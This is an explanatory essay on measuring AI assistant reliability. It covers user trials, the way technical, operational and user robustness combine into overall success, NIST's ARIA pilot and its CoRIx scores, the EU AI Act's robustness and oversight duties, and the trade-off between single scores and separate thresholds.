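Trials with people are expensive. At 5 dollars each, the 650 workers in the main ChatBench study cost 3,250 dollars before bonuses and fees, and doctors would cost far more. A trial with one decision per person needs about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises the requirement to about 650 people per group. A company that wants separate answers for five types of customers would need several thousand participants.

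Small studies can still find problems, but they provide little evidence about which users have them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a trial in which five researchers tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, with and without an AI agent. They worked faster with the agent, but the trial was too small to show whether this was true in every field. The five also co-wrote the report and knew when they were using the agent, so their expectations may have affected how hard they worked. They published their session logs for others to check.

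People in the control group may use AI anyway. If a system raises success by 10 points but a fifth of the control group secretly use it, the trial will show a difference of only 8 points. Researchers can check for this or ask participants about it afterwards. Banning AI also changes what the trial measures, since many people would now use some chatbot even if the company didn't provide one.

Paid participants have little at stake. ChatBench offered 10 cents for each right answer, which may encourage some effort but is far less than a customer would lose with a refund. The researchers also gave participants their questions, so the study could not show whether people know when to ask for help. A trial with the telephone company's own customers would solve both problems, but the company could not deliberately give them wrong advice about their money.

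Most trials are too short to show what people learn. Participants in *Lost in Simulation* needed about 35 to 40 minutes for all their tasks. Over several months, customers might learn to mention their contract, or they might stop checking the assistant's answers. A longer trial with the same people could measure both changes if the company doesn't replace the model before it ends.

Models often change before researchers publish their results. *Lost in Simulation* could not use Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the models in the original τ-bench study, because Anthropic had retired it in October 2025. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to fix the model version for the whole study. This keeps the comparison fair, but the results can still go out of date. Repeating the study on a smaller scale with the new model can show whether people still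 miss out on as much of its good advice. To do this, other researchers need the original tasks, recruitment rules and marking scheme as well as the results.

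## Can the three be combined into one verdict on reliability?

A company can combine its results on technical, operational and user robustness into one figure, but averaging them is wrong because an excellent result on one can't make up for a poor result on another. The billing assistant helps a customer only if the model answers correctly, the service delivers that answer intact, and the customer understands it well enough to use it.

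### Why an average misleads

Suppose the model gives a correct answer in 98% of conversations. The service delivers 97% of those correct answers intact, and customers correctly use 60% of the correct answers that reach them. The average of the three rates is 85%. The chance that all three stages succeed is much lower:

P(A) × P(D | A) × P(U | A and D) = 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.60 ≈ 57%.

A is a correct answer, D is intact delivery, U is correct use, and the vertical bar means "given that".

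The last two rates are conditional, so the formula holds even if failures at different stages are linked. But it only works if testers measure delivery among correct answers, and use among correct answers that arrived. If they instead measured each rate over all conversations, the chance of complete success could be from 55% to 60%. It would be 55% if no conversation contained two failures, and 60% if the model and the service failed only in conversations where the customer failed too.

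An average of 85% also hides differences between systems. If all three rates are 85%, the chance of complete success is about 61%, but if two are 100% and the third is 55%, the chance is 55%. The average is a poor guide to which rate to improve. With the original rates, one more percentage point of correct use adds 0.95 points to overall success, while one more point of model accuracy adds 0.58, yet either change raises the average by a third of a point.

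Some customers get the right result even when the model or the service fails. In this example, about 4.9% of conversations end without an intact correct answer. If half of the customers in those conversations notice the problem and find the answer elsewhere, overall success rises from 57.0% to 59.5%. Catching errors matters more with a weaker model. If the model were right only 70% of the time and the same share of customers caught and corrected the failure, overall success would rise from 41% to 57%.

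The three stages do not correspond exactly to the three kinds of robustness. A customer who leaves out her contract type may get a wrong answer, which lowers the first rate even though this is a user robustness problem. The first rate therefore has to be measured on users' own messages. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, models named a relevant condition far more often when they had all the facts than in conversations with participants. Starting the multiplication with the higher rate would have left out the loss from incomplete questions.

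### How NIST's ARIA pilot builds a score

NIST's ARIA programme tries to combine scripted tests and tests with people into one measurement. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The pilot had three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to respect people's diets and allergies, and in Pathfinder, it had to help plan a trip without inventing facts. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that the scenarios are harmless substitutes for more serious risks. For example, a plot spoiler stands in for private data or dangerous information.

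Each application went through three levels of testing:

- In model testing, a script sent the application fixed prompts to check that it could do what its developers claimed.
- In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules.
- In field testing, people used it for its ordinary purpose until they felt they had the information they needed.

Red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires, and trained annotators read the conversations. An application broke its rules if it released forbidden content or withheld permitted content, so it could not pass by refusing every request.

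The Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) combines this evidence in a measurement tree. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines such a tree as a hierarchy in which each point summarises the points below it by a stated rule. The lowest points are individual annotations and questionnaire answers, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher numbers mean more risk. The points above them summarise the answers to each question. Above those, one score summarises the annotators' judgments and another the testers' perceptions, and their average is the score for that level of testing. The overall score is the highest, or worst, of the scores for the three levels of testing.

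The travel application's red-teaming scores were 3.52 from annotators and 2.24 from testers, which average 2.88. Its scores at the other two levels were lower, so 2.88 is also its overall score. The table gives the results NIST published for three of the applications.

| Score for risk (0 to 10) | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
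| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Taking the highest score stops a good result at one level from hiding a bad result at another, which was one of the aims of the design. If NIST had averaged the three levels, application C would have scored 4.16 instead of 6.30. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) warns that in a single overall score, strengths can obscure weaknesses in unrelated areas. Its example tree shows four kinds of risk side by side, each with its own score, and has no single number at the top. The pilot scored only one of them, the risk that an application is not valid and reliable.

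However, the lower parts of the tree still use averages. In field testing, annotators gave application A a score of 7.41 for superfluous information, but averaging reduced this to 3.06 across all the annotators' questions and 2.36 across field testing as a whole. Superfluous information may do little harm on a travel site, but averaging could also hide a serious fault if annotators recorded it under only one question.

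### What the pilot found

Greenberg and colleagues found that annotators and testers judged the applications more favourably than unfavourably overall. The recurring problems were unnatural dialogue, unnecessary content and broken rules.

Application C shows why it helps to show the results for each level. It did badly on scripted prompts, but people who used it for their own meals were mostly satisfied. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the model struggled with single automated prompts, or the prompts did not resemble real use. Each would need a different fix, and readers cannot tell from the overall score of 6.30 which one applies. The high scores in model testing also came from small samples.

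Users and annotators sometimes disagreed about the same kind of fault. In field testing, annotators gave application B an average score of 3.26 for broken rules, but the field testers' median score for revealed spoilers was 0. The gap is only suggestive because the two scores are different statistics. But it is plausible, since someone who has not seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, just as a customer may not recognise a wrong refund deadline.

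Application B's overall score also depends heavily on how the questionnaire results are summarised. The researchers used the median of five results on field testers' perceptions. Three of the five (on helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction) were 5.00, the middle of the scale, so the median was 5.00. The average was 3.33. Using the average instead would lower the field-testing score to 3.46, make red teaming the worst level, and reduce the overall score from 4.29 to 3.55.

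Choices like this are easier to defend when researchers make them before seeing the results. After testing had finished in the pilot, NIST decided which questions to include in the index. It says evaluators can make this decision at the design stage in future evaluations.

The published scores have no error margins, and the three worked examples draw on only 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 sessions. Across the whole pilot, when NIST asked annotators whether an application had broken a rule, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. Each score also comes from a different application doing a different task, so Greenberg and colleagues do not rank the models by score.

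### What the pilot leaves untested

The pilot was not designed to find most operational faults. The plan required each application to return to the same starting state before every session throughout the evaluation. This made sessions comparable but excluded the kind of updates that caused several of the failures at Anthropic and OpenAI. The plan also had no test that overloaded the service, disconnected a component or restored an old search index. It treated applications as if they had nearly finished their own testing before release.

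Some operational faults could still affect the scores by accident. Annotators judged whether information was out of date, so an old policy page might raise an application's risk score. They could not tell from the conversation whether the page was old or the model had ignored a new one. The software that connected the applications to NIST reported whether each request produced a reply, but the published trees do not include missing replies. They also leave out field testers' answers about whether they found information quickly.

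The pilot tested technical robustness only in part. The meal script includes requests to adapt the same barbecue recipes for a vegetarian, for eight people, and for someone with a nut allergy. Each request should produce a different answer, so the script tests whether the model adapts to new requirements, not whether it gives the same answer when a request is reworded.

Its evidence on user robustness is also limited. Field testers said whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but the index leaves these answers out, and nobody checked what they did afterwards. The pilot had no group doing the same tasks without an application. The plan called for federal government volunteers, who may differ from the public in education and experience. A good CoRIx score is therefore not evidence that a billing assistant would still work after an update,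 or that its customers would get their refunds.

NIST is still developing the method. The pilot report lists plans to measure uncertainty, weight questions differently and cover more contexts. In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. Others can now use the approach to plan evaluations beyond the pilot, but the manual does not add the missing operational tests to the pilot's results. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a separate draft, proposes a four-stage method for designing a set of tests around an organisation's own goals. Public comments closed on 6 October.

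### When one repair causes another problem

A single score can also hide the side effects of a repair. When Thinking Machines made a model do its calculations in a fixed order, for example, the number of requests one chip could handle fell from about 38 a second to 24. An operator who made this change without adding chips would make the answers more stable but leave the service less able to cope with a busy hour.

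The opposite trade-off can also occur. When Anthropic tried to make Claude Code more pleasant to use by shortening waits and replies, the quality of its work fell.

There is less evidence that steadier answers increase over-reliance, but they plausibly could, because some people check an assistant by asking the same question twice. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent between attempts. It will give the same right answer twice in 81% of cases and the same wrong answer twice in 1%. If a customer trusts only matching answers, about 1.2% of the answers she trusts will be wrong. If the model instead gives the same answer at every attempt and is still right on 90% of questions, repeating the question will catch no errors, and 10% of the answers she trusts will be wrong.

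That calculation shows how much protection she would lose, but not how people would behave. To find out, researchers could randomly assign users to a steady or an unsteady version of an assistant, with the same overall accuracy, and compare how often each group follows wrong advice. Steadiness may also help people by making the assistant's limits easier to learn, as Bean and colleagues suggest.

Added checks can also cause failures. Suppose the telephone company has a second model review every answer. The check corrects half of the wrong answers, which raises the share of answers that are correct from 98% to 99%. But it sometimes times out or blocks a correct answer, so the share of correct answers that arrive intact falls from 97% to 95%. If customers still use 60% of those correctly, overall success falls from 57.0% to 56.4%.

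The check may still be worth having. It cuts wrong answers by one percentage point and raises missing correct answers by two, so the company gains if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a missing one. These figures are invented, but the problem occurs in practice. OpenAI's outage on 4 March began with a safeguard that had paused some operations.

Warnings become less useful as a model improves, because a larger share of them are false alarms. Suppose a warning appears on 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. When 2% of answers are wrong, about one warning in seven is justified. If developers reduce errors to 0.5% without changing the warning system, only about one in 26 is justified. Customers may reasonably start to ignore the warnings, including the justified ones. How quickly they would do so can't be calculated from these rates and would have to be measured in a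 trial.

After fixing a problem with one kind of robustness, a company should retest all three. The extra tests can be small when the fix has no obvious way of affecting the other two kinds. But if a faster model also answers differently, or a new check delays every reply, the company needs to do more than repeat the test that the change was meant to pass.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

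The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) also does not set out a single verdict. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 14 covers human oversight. A system that sorts emergency patients by urgency is high-risk, but a telephone company's billing assistant normally is not, so the company could treat the articles as optional guidance.

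Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, including those from contact with people or other systems. The article mentions backup plans and technical redundancy as possible measures. It therefore covers much of technical and operational robustness without separating the two.

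Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop the system. This overlaps with user robustness but is narrower. The article mainly addresses excessive trust in the system and does not mention the harm done when people reject correct advice. It also concerns overseers, who may not be the people who ask the system questions or receive its decisions.

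Because the duties are separate, a provider can't skip oversight because its model is accurate, or excuse an unstable model by adding a human overseer. This is sensible, since even doctors in the medical trials accepted some wrong advice and rejected some right advice. But the Act sets no minimum success rate for overseers, so a hospital could have a clear display, a working stop button and trained staff, and still catch few of the system's errors.

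The robustness duty can be criticized as vague. Article 15 does not specify which disturbances a system must withstand or how much performance it may lose, so a provider and a regulator could disagree about what is "appropriate" without either misreading the text. The phrase "as resilient as possible" is no clearer, since another backup would make almost any service a little more resilient.

A general law could hardly set one robustness figure for both medical triage and exam marking. The EU AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Under Article 15, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of robustness that its provider tested and that users can expect. Buyers can check this claim if the instructions name the disturbances, but a bare figure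 such as "95% robustness" would be incomplete.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as medical triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

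### Separate thresholds or a single score?

The case for a single score is that decisions are often simple. A company has to choose which assistant to buy and whether to release it. With separate results, readers still have to weigh a small gain in accuracy against a small loss in speed themselves. A published formula at least shows how its author weighed them.

The measurement tree offers a compromise. As Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, a single number is "often insufficient" to describe performance, and ARIA's trees let a reader start with the overall score and look at the details below it. Greenberg and colleagues also show mathematically when one tree is better than another. Both must have the same structure and rules, and the better tree must do at least as well at every point. If each tree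 does better at some points, this test can't rank them.

Such ties are common in practice. The original assistant has rates of 98%, 97% and 60%, while a rival might have 90%, 97% and 70%. The original has the better model, but customers use the rival's answers better. Someone who cares only about how many customers get the right result can still choose the rival, which has an overall success rate of 61% against 57%. Someone who worries about wrong answers may prefer the original, because the rival's model gives five times as many.

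Separate thresholds deal with that worry by setting a minimum for each rate, but a company that applies them mechanically can make poor decisions. Suppose it requires at least 95% for the model, 95% for delivery and 80% for correct use. A system that exactly meets all three minimums passes with 72% of its conversations succeeding, while one with rates of 98%, 97% and 79% fails even though 75% of its conversations succeed.

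The company can avoid this by using thresholds only for failures it is unwilling to trade for anything else. For the billing assistant, these might be disclosing another customer's data, issuing a refund twice or quoting a deadline from a withdrawn policy. It can reject any system that fails a threshold, however high its overall success, and choose the most successful of the rest. To measure overall success, it can give customers complete tasks on the live service and count how many get the right result.

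Setting the thresholds still requires a judgment about harm, so a pharmacy and a cinema could reasonably accept different failure rates from the same model. The ARIA design document states that NIST does not define measurement thresholds, and the pilot plan rules out using ARIA for certification.

Requiring a system to pass every test makes good systems more likely to fail, without making bad ones more likely to pass. If each test gives a system that misses its requirement at most a 5% chance of passing, a system that misses any one requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But a good system with a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests will pass all three only 73% of the time. The smallest test of serious failures requires 119 conversations without one. A service with a true failure rate of 1% passes that test 30% of the time and would pass three such tests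 less than 3% of the time, so a company that wants separate thresholds needs larger tests.

### Do the three kinds overlap too much to separate?

One objection to separate results is that real failures seldom have a single cause. In some of the failed ChatBench conversations, for example, users asked incomplete questions and the model did not make up for what was missing. Attributing these failures entirely to the model or to the users would be arbitrary.

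The objection is right about blame, but weaker as an argument against separate tests. A tester can learn whether a particular change would prevent a failure without dividing the failure between causes. If the model succeeds when a tester adds the missing fact, then asking users for that fact is a possible repair. If the model also succeeds after developers train it to ask follow-up questions, that training is another possible repair. Knowing about both repairs is useful, even if the shares of blame add up to more than 100%.

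Testing each kind of robustness alone can underestimate failures when disturbances overlap, because they can make each other worse. Suppose the billing assistant fails in 2% of conversations under ordinary conditions and in 6% when customers write in a hurry. During heavy load, the service switches to a smaller model, which raises the failure rate to 5% for carefully written messages. If the two effects added up, hurried messages under heavy load would fail 9% of the time. But the smaller model may be much worse at handling abbreviations and missing words, so the true rate could be 20%, and neither separate test would reveal the additional 11 points.

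To find such effects, the company has to test combinations. Two kinds of message (hurried or careful), two loads (heavy or normal) and two kinds of customer (new or experienced) make eight combinations. Testing them all at 119 conversations each would take 952 conversations. A smaller programme could start with disturbances that tend to occur together. For example, a price rise brings more traffic, new policy pages and customers with unfamiliar questions in the same week.
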